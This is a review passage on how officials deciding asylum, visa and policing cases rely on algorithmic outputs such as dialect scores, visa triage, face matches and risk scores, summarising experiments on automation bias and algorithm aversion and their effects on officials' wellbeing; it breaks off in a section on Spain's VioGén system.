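# Psychological effects on officials who use AI-assisted decisions on asylum, visas and policing

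## The officials, the tools and the psychological terms

Immigration authorities and police forces in many countries now show officials a computer system's output before they make a decision about a person. The output may be a category, a percentage, a few paragraphs of text or a pair of photographs. An official usually still signs the decision. *Decision-maker* here means that official, whether a caseworker, visa officer, border officer or police officer. Psychologists first noticed in cockpit crews that people who work beside automation may check less for themselves, and lawyers and scholars of public administration have since studied the question in government offices. Fewer studies examine how the job affects officials' health.

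### Three cases from start to finish

An asylum claim in Germany begins in person at a branch of the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), the only authority that may register it, according to *Registration of the asylum application* in AIDA, a database on European asylum systems. At registration, software compares the applicant's picture with those on file to prevent duplicates, according to Migration Data Portal's *AI-enabled identification management of the German Federal Office for Migration and Refugees*. Other programs transcribe Arabic names and report how common a spelling is in the claimed country of origin, analyse phone data, and classify dialects. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research dates these three tools to 2017, after Franco A., a German far-right extremist, had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. In 2023 the Federal Administrative Court struck down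 the regular extraction of phone data.

The office uses its dialect program, DIAS, when an applicant over 14 has no identity papers or papers that look forged. A staff member dials an in-house number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two or three minutes. The program compares the recording with statistical models of Dari, Persian and five Arabic dialects and returns percentages, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the constitutional-law blog Verfassungsblog, reports that the office puts the rate of correct recognition at up to 85%, and that prominent linguists doubt such analyses are reliable at all.

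The result then goes to the hearing. If it contradicts the applicant's account, the interviewer can ask more pointed questions, and the applicant can object and offer other evidence. The decision-maker still has to judge whether the account is credible and whether the person would be in danger if returned. An applicant without papers often has little evidence of his origin beyond his story and his speech. The percentage is officially only a clue, but AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reported that it had strongly influenced some cases. BAMF could not state precisely how its officials weigh it.

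In Canada, software sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad into routine and complex files before an officer opens them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began this in 2018 with applications from China and India and extended it to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). The program automatically approves eligibility for routine files and sends complex ones to an officer for a full review. It cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. For both kinds of file, an officer checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal background, and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the same sequence for visitor records and states that the officer can overturn the program's approval.

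*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's impact assessment for the visitor-visa system. According to the assessment, officers are not told the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file. This only partly shields them from the system's influence, since an officer who receives a file for full review may guess that the system did not approve it automatically. IRCC appears to recognize this risk, because it trains officers that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse.

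Officers may also read the file through Chinook, a spreadsheet-based display that condenses it. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, but condensing the file still affects what officers read. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) credits the tool with an 18–30% gain in efficiency. Das and colleagues recount complaints from immigration lawyers that some officers relied on the condensed version and sent out refusals in generic wording.

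Police handle a face-recognition alert within minutes. Officers load a watchlist of photographs, for example of people wanted on a warrant, into the system and point a camera at a street. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, measures its similarity to every face on the list and raises an alert when the similarity exceeds a preset threshold. An officer then compares the two pictures. Officers decide whether the pictures show the same person, whether to stop that person and, after questions and perhaps an identity check, whether to make an arrest. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2021), a review of automation in policing, reports that British police have used this "assisted" form of the technique, while San Francisco, Boston and Portland have banned facial recognition.

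### Five kinds of output and the cost of checking them

The effort of checking a computer's output is itself a cause of over-reliance. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, summarise experiments in which people relied too heavily on a computer even when they had only one task, and did so more when its output was complicated to verify. A heavy mental load can cause over-reliance even in people who have little trust in the system. Most of this research comes from aviation, healthcare and similar fields, so at best it is evidence about workers comparable to asylum, visa and police officials.

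A *triage or risk category* sorts a file before anyone has read it. An official can check the category only by doing the full assessment that the sorting was meant to save. Canadian programmes differ on whether officers see the category. Officers handling work permit applications made inside Canada do see it. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a spreadsheet that lists the triage result next to key facts from the application in a neutral layout, and a manual stating that the groupings carry no guidance about risk. For overseas visitor visas, the department withholds the system's analysis from officers. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* also lists a fraud-detection tool for risk assessment units, whose output does not go directly to the officers who decide individual applications. Withholding a category prevents officers from relying on it, but also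 from noticing when it is wrong.

An official who receives a *generated summary or search answer*, new text that a language model writes from longer documents, can check it against the original, but has to read the original to do so. All British asylum caseworkers have had both types of tool since April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, and their interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summaries in the pilot version gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to find the passage. The search tool's design requires caseworkers to open the full country note as well. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the generated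 text against its source. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements because nothing in the text shows that something is missing.

A *face match* seems the easiest output to check, since the officer has two pictures and, in the street, the person. The street check takes only a few minutes, but if the match is wrong, the police have stopped an innocent passer-by. When few of the people scanned are wanted, a large share of alerts can be false. In an invented example, 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, which makes about ten false alerts. More than half of the 19 alerts then point to the wrong person, although the software misidentifies very few of the faces it scans. Overlooking how rare wanted people are is the base rate fallacy, which Adensamer and Klausner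 count among the main problems of automated policing at scale. They add that large biometric databases tend to produce a close match even when the real culprit is not in them. If investigators search such a database with a still photograph, the suspect is not there to question, so checking the match means looking for independent evidence.

A *risk score for a person* estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as commit another crime. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that several US states use in their courts. An official can check whether the inputs, such as the number of past convictions, are correct, but not whether the probability is. If a man with a score of 30% reoffends, that does not prove the score wrong, and if the official detains him because of the score, nobody learns what he would have done. Only the records of many people can show whether such scores are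 accurate, and no single official has those. Adensamer and Klausner cite a test in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as COMPAS. The German dialect percentages also belong in this group because they are probabilities about individuals, although they concern where a person comes from, not what he will do. An official can partly check them by asking about the person's home town or getting a linguist's opinion, but this delays the decision.

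The last category is the *predicted place or route*, such as the streets where software forecasts the next burglaries or the stretch of border where it forecasts smuggling. Police can check a forecast by going there, but this takes patrol hours and the results are hard to interpret. If the street is empty, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have scared the burglar off, and even an arrest may only show that officers find more crime where they spend more time. The forecasts are also based on records of earlier policing, which reflect its gaps and prejudices. Adensamer and Klausner describe one model, which borrows its method from seismology, as little more than a moving average. They also note that the German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using a program called PRECOBS after disappointing or inconclusive results.

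### When advice is right and when it is wrong

Any of these outputs can count as advice, which an official accepts or rejects and which is itself right or wrong.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The official accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance: a commission error, or an omission error where the system was silent |
| **The official rejects it** | Under-reliance: the official discards good advice | Appropriate reliance: a justified override |

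*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An *override* is any decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Overrides can be good or bad, so a high number of them is not in itself proof of appropriate or inappropriate reliance.

A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. Suppose a man grew up near a border, where people mix two dialects, and the software assigns him to the neighbouring country. He correctly names the streets of his home town, but the official relies on the software's percentage and refuses him. An *omission error* is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, an officer who studied a wanted woman's photograph that morning does not look up when she walks past the camera, because no alert comes. Kazim and Tomlinson, drawing on earlier psychological work, connect omission errors with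 systems that raise alerts and commission errors with systems that recommend an action.

*Automation bias*, the habit behind both errors, means relying on a computer's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers still use the 1996 definition, which describes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The habit is invisible as long as the software is right, because an official who checks everything and one who checks nothing will both land in the top left cell of the table. An organisation can tell them apart with a *planted test case*, a case with a known correct answer that it puts into the normal workflow to see whether reviewers catch an error. A *dip sample*, a small set of finished cases drawn for a quality check, can find bad decisions but often cannot show how the official reached them. Agreement between official and machine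 is weak evidence for the same reason. IRCC monitors whether officers reach the same positive findings as its work-permit tools, but this tests the tools properly only if the officers form their view before they see the result.

People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting an algorithm's advice even where following it would improve decisions. In one experiment that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, participants at first trusted an automated aid, saw it make mistakes, and then distrusted even reliable aids unless someone explained why the aid might err.

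*Selective adherence* mixes the two tendencies, in that the official follows advice when it fits a stereotype about the person and discounts it when it does not. A caseworker who believes that applicants from one country lie about their origin might treat an unfavourable dialect result as proof and blame a favourable one on a bad phone line. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes, and it can occur without a stereotype or a computer. An interviewer who forms an opinion early in reading a file is open to it. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF does not specifically train its staff on automation bias or selective adherence.

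Using the table requires being able to tell right advice from wrong. A face match can usually be checked, since the person in the street either is or is not the one on the list, and a summary can be compared with its transcript. Asylum decisions themselves are much harder to check. They depend heavily on whether an official believes the applicant, outside evidence is scarce, and outcomes vary widely between decision-makers. Verfassungsblog's *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) argues that this leaves no "ground truth" against which to measure a machine. A researcher can therefore show that a tool changed an asylum decision, but not that it made the decision worse.

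*Human oversight*, which some laws require, means review by a person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome.

### What the work can do to the official

*Workload* is the amount, pace and mental difficulty of a person's work, and software can increase one of these while reducing another. IRCC wants its tools to handle straightforward cases so that officers can concentrate on complex ones. Officers may then handle fewer files but find each one harder. This is an inference from the design, not a finding about how Canadian officers feel.

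Four conditions are easy to confuse. The examples below are invented but use real tasks. *Burnout* is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged stress at work. A visa officer who has handled only disputed files for a year and a half is tired before the day starts, no longer thinks of applicants as people, and gets less done than she used to. *Secondary traumatic stress* means trauma symptoms from hearing or reading about other people's trauma. An asylum caseworker wakes at night picturing a torture scene from a transcript and puts off opening the next file from the same country. In theory, an AI summary might spare him some of the detail, or it might put the worst passages closer together.

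*Moral distress* is the strain of knowing the right thing to do but being prevented from doing it. For example, a caseworker suspects that the dialect result for a man from a border region is wrong and wants a linguist's opinion, but her manager refuses the delay and she has to decide by Friday. *Moral injury* is lasting guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. A police officer arrests a father in front of his children because of a face match, then learns at the station that he has the wrong man. Months later he is still ashamed, and angry at the superiors who assured him the system was reliable. He may sleep well and like his job, so a questionnaire about exhaustion would not detect his moral injury.

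Adensamer and Klausner argue that the debate on police automation should consider the rights of the employees who have to work with these systems, as well as those of the people the police stop or search. Whether a tool changes decisions and whether it changes the officials who make them are separate questions that need different evidence. To answer the first, researchers have to compare the same or closely similar cases with and without the tool, if possible cases with known right answers. Case files are of little help with the second, so researchers have to follow officials for months, before and after the tool arrives, and compare them with colleagues who work without it. The two effects can occur separately, since an official may follow wrong advice and feel no strain, while a colleague may catch every error but damage her health in doing so.

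## Experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice

Psychologists have several explanations for why people stop checking once a computer has given them an answer, including the effort that checking takes. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) summarises research that attributes automation bias partly to "cognitive laziness", a reluctance to search for more information and think it through.

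Trust can have the same effect. An official who has watched a system get hundreds of cases right expects it to get the next one right and looks less closely. This is often sensible, but it makes a rare error hard to catch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think such trust may explain why researchers have found automation bias in aviation and healthcare, where staff use reliable automation every day. Trust can also fall when a system makes mistakes, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews studies in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they had some control over it.

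Time pressure directly reduces checking, because an officer with ten seconds can read a recommendation but not the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that time pressure and complex tasks may both increase over-reliance.

Anchoring occurs when people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little for later evidence. An officer may study two photographs carefully and still accept a weaker likeness than they otherwise would because the pair is labelled "match". Extra time would help officers who rush, but it may not correct anchoring.

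### A low score for a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three online experiments in the Netherlands, all about a school board. They chose this setting because parents and other laypeople can sit on Dutch school boards, so an ordinary citizen is a realistic decision-maker. Each participant played a board member who had to let one of three teachers go at the end of a trial year. A table showed a personnel officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

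Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made the teachers' scores conflict with their written assessments. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a positive or mixed assessment, while a colleague with a higher score had a negative one. Participants who dismissed the teacher with the 4 had therefore followed the score over the written assessment. The researchers tested for automation bias by checking whether more participants did this when the score came from an algorithm.

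In study 1, conducted with 605 citizens in February 2020, 11.5% of those who saw an algorithm's score followed it, against 11.9% of those who saw the same score from human experts. Roughly four in five people in each group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. In study 2, conducted with 904 citizens in March 2020, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. That difference was not statistically significant, and pooling the two samples did not change this. The pooled sample was large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so the studies could have missed a smaller effect.

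Study 3 repeated the task with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. They worked in ministries, municipalities, the police, defence and other bodies, which makes them comparable to asylum and visa officials. They followed the algorithm's advice less often than advice from human experts (4.8% against 8.6%), a statistically significant difference.

The timing probably mattered, because the Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent. An algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria selected applications for scrutiny, and the data protection authority ruled that both this selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. A third of the participants in study 3 named the scandal as an example of how public bodies use algorithms.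 Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer statistically significant. This supports the idea that the civil servants were reacting to the scandal, though people who follow such news may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Studies 2 and 3 also tested selective adherence. For half of the participants, the low-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, instead of a typical Dutch name. The researchers analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent.

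| Share who dismissed the low-scoring teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2: 792 citizens, March 2020 | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3: 1,203 civil servants, February 2021 | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The citizens in study 2 were more willing to act on a bad score when it fitted a negative stereotype, but the evidence is thin. The p-value was 0.042 on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc excluded people who had not read the task properly, the difference was in the same direction but no longer significant. Selective adherence did not replicate among the civil servants, the only sample of officials. The effect was reversed, as they were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than the Dutch one (two-sided p = 0.020).

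Study 2 also provides no evidence that algorithms make prejudice worse by seeming neutral and so making people feel free to act on their biases. Among the citizens who saw an algorithm's score, the teacher's name made little difference, with 11.6% dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 10.6% the Dutch one. Most of the overall difference came from those who saw a human expert's score, where the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%. The contrast between the two groups could be due to chance.

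Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants alert to discrimination, but say they cannot tell how long this lasts. They also consider that officials may hide their prejudices when surveyed through a panel with government ties. The two explanations lead to different expectations about how these officials behave in their daily work.

In other experiments on selective adherence, laypeople took the role of judges in the American criminal justice system. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Green and Chen found in 2019 that participants followed a risk prediction more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants barely changed their predictions in response to the algorithm's, even when they learned how accurate the algorithm was or earned money for correct answers.

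The teacher experiments show that most people will overrule a score when they have a reason to. The task had no right answer, so the experiments could not measure whether people overrule scores wisely. Participants had read that the score was 95% accurate, so some who ignored it may have rejected good advice.

### Police officers and predicted escape routes

Police officers' prior beliefs come from experience as well as stereotypes, and Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how that experience affects their trust in AI in *‘Just like I thought’*. In May and June 2021, they recruited 124 Dutch street-level officers for an online experiment modelled on a system that the Dutch police were developing. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help cordon off the area. For each crime, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route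 and recommended one of two locations. Some officers did not finish all three scenarios, which left 294 decisions to analyse.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. The recommended location either matched or contradicted officers' expectations, which the researchers had established in earlier interviews. For example, cash-machine robbers almost always flee by fast car along a motorway, so a location near the motorway matched officers' professional judgment. The recommendation came either with or without an explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway.

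On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in advice that matched their judgment at about 5.3, with or without an explanation. They rated advice that contradicted their judgment at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. Officers trusted matching advice significantly more, and those who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Explanations had no significant effect, although Selten and colleagues accept that a larger sample might reveal a small one.

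Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but even the least trusted advice scored above the midpoint of the scale. The officers were somewhat less convinced by unexpected advice, but they did not distrust it. Selten and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which may be right, but an officer who knows that robbers nearly always take the motorway has good grounds to doubt a machine that sends her elsewhere. Because the robbers were imaginary, nobody could check where they went, so the experiment cannot distinguish bias from sound judgment. It does show that experience counted for more than a short explanation among serving police officers.

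Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations more detailed than a single sentence. Participants chose where to send a police patrol. They read investigation notes, picked one of several possible crime hotspots, saw which one an AI assistant had picked, and then made a final choice. They did this eight times, with three minutes for each round, and won or lost ten points each time. One group saw only the assistant's choice. The others also saw its reasons as text, graphics or both, including its confidence and the weight of factors such as past crime, geography and weather.

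The researchers first recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers, because serving officers were hesitant to take part, and then 180 laypeople. No form of explanation improved either group's ability to tell when to rely on the assistant. The retired officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust, an average of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 against 41 for the others, but did not make better decisions. The officers' results are only suggestive because 12 people were spread over four conditions, while the lack of improvement among the 180 laypeople is a firmer finding.

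Mehrotra and colleagues fixed the right answers in advance so that the assistant was correct in four of the eight rounds and the notes in five. On average, the retired officers chose correctly in four rounds and the laypeople in three. With or without explanations, the officers scored no higher than they would have by copying the assistant every time, and they would have scored higher by always following the notes.

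Participants' written comments help explain this. Half of the retired officers said that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's recommendation, and Mehrotra and colleagues think that they used it mainly to confirm their intuition. One officer called predictive policing "fundamentally wrong", a view that no explanation could have changed. Twelve of the laypeople described the effort mechanism, saying that they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow because checking the recommendation was too much trouble. People have to check explanations too, so a long one can add to the workload that leads them to stop checking.

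### Fair and discriminatory advice

European Commission researchers tested whether human reviewers catch an algorithm that discriminates, as lawmakers often expect them to. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the other one.

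This does not necessarily mean that they were careless. Discrimination is usually visible only in a pattern of decisions, and a reviewer sees one case at a time. A loan officer's system might recommend an Italian applicant over a foreigner with a similar income. There may be a good reason for that, and the officer would have to compare hundreds of similar pairs to discover that the foreigner always loses. Asylum and visa officials face the same difficulty, because each handles only a small share of the applications that a system sorts.

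The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias by nationality. This is a concern for immigration authorities because every file includes the applicant's nationality. Access to a system also did not change how much the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, participants said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Bankers and recruiters are only roughly comparable to officials, who do not serve shareholders but do have employers with targets and priorities.

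### Matching faces

In face-comparison experiments, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure whether advice makes people more accurate as well as whether it changes their minds.

People are surprisingly bad at matching faces without help. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested thirty officers at their own desks in the Sydney passport office. Students walked up to the officers, who compared each one with a photograph on a laptop showing either the student or someone similar. The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The test was easier than real passport checks because the genuine photographs were only days old and the impostors came from a small and varied group of students, whereas a real fraudster can look for a document whose owner resembles him.

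Officers' accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job, although some had over twenty years' experience and others had only just started. White and colleagues suspect that officers do not learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. On a standard test of face matching, the officers averaged 79%, about the same as the general population's 81%. Accuracy varied widely between officers. Some made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

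Face recognition software can make the officer's task harder by selecting lookalikes. When someone applies for an Australian passport, a program searches for the applicant's face among existing passport holders and shows an officer the eight most similar ones, in case the person already has a passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. In half of the lists, one of the eight pictures was a photograph of the applicant taken several years earlier. Untrained students gave the wrong answer for more than half of the adult faces and about 60% of the children's.

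White and colleagues then compared 24 passport officers who use the program in their daily work with 48 untrained people, and found no difference. Seven specialist examiners, who have more training and spend much of their day on detailed comparisons, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. In a benchmark test, the program had put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches. They conclude that errors by the person checking the list could cut the whole system's accuracy to roughly half of what such benchmarks suggest. The study tested officials directly, with a tool like the one they use, but it measured their skill more than their deference because the program listed candidates without giving a verdict.

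Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed participants pairs of faces with a label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". According to the summary in Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the labels were correct in 60% of cases and wrong in 20%. Participants were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though they had been told to ignore it. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

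*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested that suggestion with 376 volunteers in Maryland in May 2019. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that either a computer or a human had supplied it. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels contained no real information.

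To find out what the labels did, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual judgment. It separates how well someone can tell two kinds of pair apart, the sensitivity *d′*, from how much likeness they require before they answer "same", the criterion *c*. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people correctly accept and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve of a normal distribution. Then

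*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A low *c* describes someone who is quick to answer "same".

| Label shown with the faces | Same-person pairs accepted (*H*) | Different-person pairs accepted (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| No label | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The three *d′* values are statistically indistinguishable, whereas *d′* would have dropped if the labels had distracted people from the faces. The labels instead shifted the criterion, which fits anchoring. Volunteers who saw the label "same person" accepted less likeness as a match, and in the middle of the seven-point answer scale this was enough to turn "I am not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person".

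This matters for live face recognition, in which software alerts an officer only when it finds a match. The officer never sees the label "different people", so any shift in his criterion would make him more likely to accept the match. This is an inference from Howard and colleagues' experiment, in which the volunteers were not police officers and did not judge anyone in person.

Advice from an accurate system improves people's decisions on average. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reviews five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people saw the verdicts of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. Participants became more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They overturned some of its correct verdicts and accepted some of its errors.

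Hua and colleagues found the same in 2025 with 129 American volunteers, who were not recruited for experience with faces. For each of 78 pairs of faces, the volunteers gave an answer, saw a system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the 92.3% they would have scored by always agreeing with the system. On the six pairs the system got wrong, seeing its answer made them less accurate than they had been on their own.

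Thus the same people showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion within about twenty minutes. They could not tell which of the machine's verdicts were wrong, but they did not generally trust it too much or too little. To spot its errors, they would have had to be good enough at matching faces not to need it.

Impostors are rarer in real systems than in these simulations. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real conditions with three experiments in which only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants saw the real output of a system that made no errors on these faces, but none of them matched its accuracy. Those who saw only the system's verdict were as accurate as those who saw a similarity score, but they were more inclined to answer "match" and became over-confident about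 difficult pairs. A score at least shows an officer when a match was close to the threshold.

### Why some experiments find automation bias and others do not

The teacher experiments found no automation bias, while the face experiments found that advice influenced people considerably. Much of this contradiction comes from what the researchers compared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's to isolate what is special about algorithms. On this measure, someone who defers equally to both shows no automation bias. Howard and colleagues tested in one experiment both whether advice influenced people and whether its source mattered. Wrongful matches were about 8 or 9 percentage points more common with a "same person" label than with a "different people" label, whether volunteers thought a computer or a human had supplied it. The source made no difference, although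 the volunteers had said they distrusted other humans more than computers. The two sets of experiments are compatible because advice influences people about as much when it comes from a computer as when it comes from a person. The total influence is what matters to an immigration authority, because the usual alternative to a program's output is no advice at all.

How easily people can see the contradicting evidence also matters. In the teacher task, it took up one or two sentences in the same table as the score, so ignoring it would have saved no effort. Officials often have to search a transcript or a whole file for it, which would probably make them rely on the advice more. The teacher experiments therefore show what officials do once they know of a conflict, but not whether they would have discovered it. The advice in the experiments above was mostly a score, a label, a location or a list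 of faces, and it came alongside the evidence, whereas a generated summary tends to replace it.

People rely on advice more when the task is hard. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), a system's verdict influenced participants more when surgical masks hid part of the faces. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants who called their own first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong verdict 33% of the time, against 6.7% of those who felt certain. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found a small effect of this kind in a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Their participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer on the advice of an AI system or a human analyst. In the harder rounds,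 they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the AI's advice and 4 points more often on the human's. Switching is not always an error, because someone who cannot see the aircraft properly has good reason to follow a well-tested system.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. They did so 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people who knew the least and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge to overestimate it. If the same is true of officials, a short introductory course could make them rely on a system more without making them better at judging it. Participants were not selected for being officials, so the experiment does not show whether this applies to officials.

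The evidence on time pressure is ambiguous. Hua and colleagues let participants see each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. With two seconds, people changed their answer after 17.7% of the system's verdicts, compared with 14.8% with ten seconds. They also gained more from its help, as one would expect of people who had seen less and had more mistakes to correct. The worrying prediction was that haste would also make them accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% with two seconds and by 31% with ten, but the difference was not significant, perhaps because the system made only two errors at each speed. In an earlier version of the experiment with easier faces, time pressure had no significant effects. In addition, the faces had vanished from the screen by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could not take a second look,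 whereas a border officer can.

Whether people follow algorithmic advice may also depend on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding what is wrong with an engine or a patient, where the answer could in principle be found. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used predictions of what people will do, where every forecaster makes mistakes and users soon notice them. The experiments here fit this pattern fairly well. Labels influenced people's judgments in face matching, which is a diagnostic task, but people predicting a teacher's performance or a robber's escape route preferred other evidence or their own experience. Asylum decisions involve both kinds of task, because an official has to establish what happened to someone and estimate what would happen after a return. Experiments on either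 kind may therefore apply to only part of the job.

Familiarity could change these results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants used the algorithm for a single decision, so they could not build up trust from a long run of correct outputs. The researchers warn that deference may grow as officials get used to systems that usually work. Some evidence for this comes from a face-matching experiment that Hua and colleagues describe, in which almost half of the people who had distrusted the system at the start said afterwards that it had helped them. A twenty-minute experiment cannot reproduce the experience of using the same system for a year, and in most of the experiments described here, participants never learned which of their decisions had been wrong.

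Finally, the decisions in these experiments had no real consequences. Officials might be more careful when the consequences are real. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. In their own study of real calls to an American child-protection hotline, staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. But accountability can also make officials more likely to follow the system, because an officer who wrongly overrides a warning has to explain himself, while one who follows it can blame the system. Which effect is stronger depends on what managers reward and punish, which experiments with volunteers do not reproduce.

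## How police, visa and immigration officers use systems in service

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, officials at work face real victims and applicants, queues, managers and the prospect of blame. Records of their work show what an official decided, but seldom how carefully she looked at the case first, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

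The Spanish Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the ministry's current rules for the system, reports more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women so far. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own police forces and do not use VioGén.

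An officer interviews the woman and fills in an online form. The 2019 version has 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, has shown extreme jealousy or has threatened suicide. The officer is also supposed to consult witnesses, documents and police databases. The program adds up the indicators' fixed weights and converts the total into a risk level, which determines how police protect the woman. At the lowest level they mostly make follow-up calls, and at the highest they may guard her round the clock.

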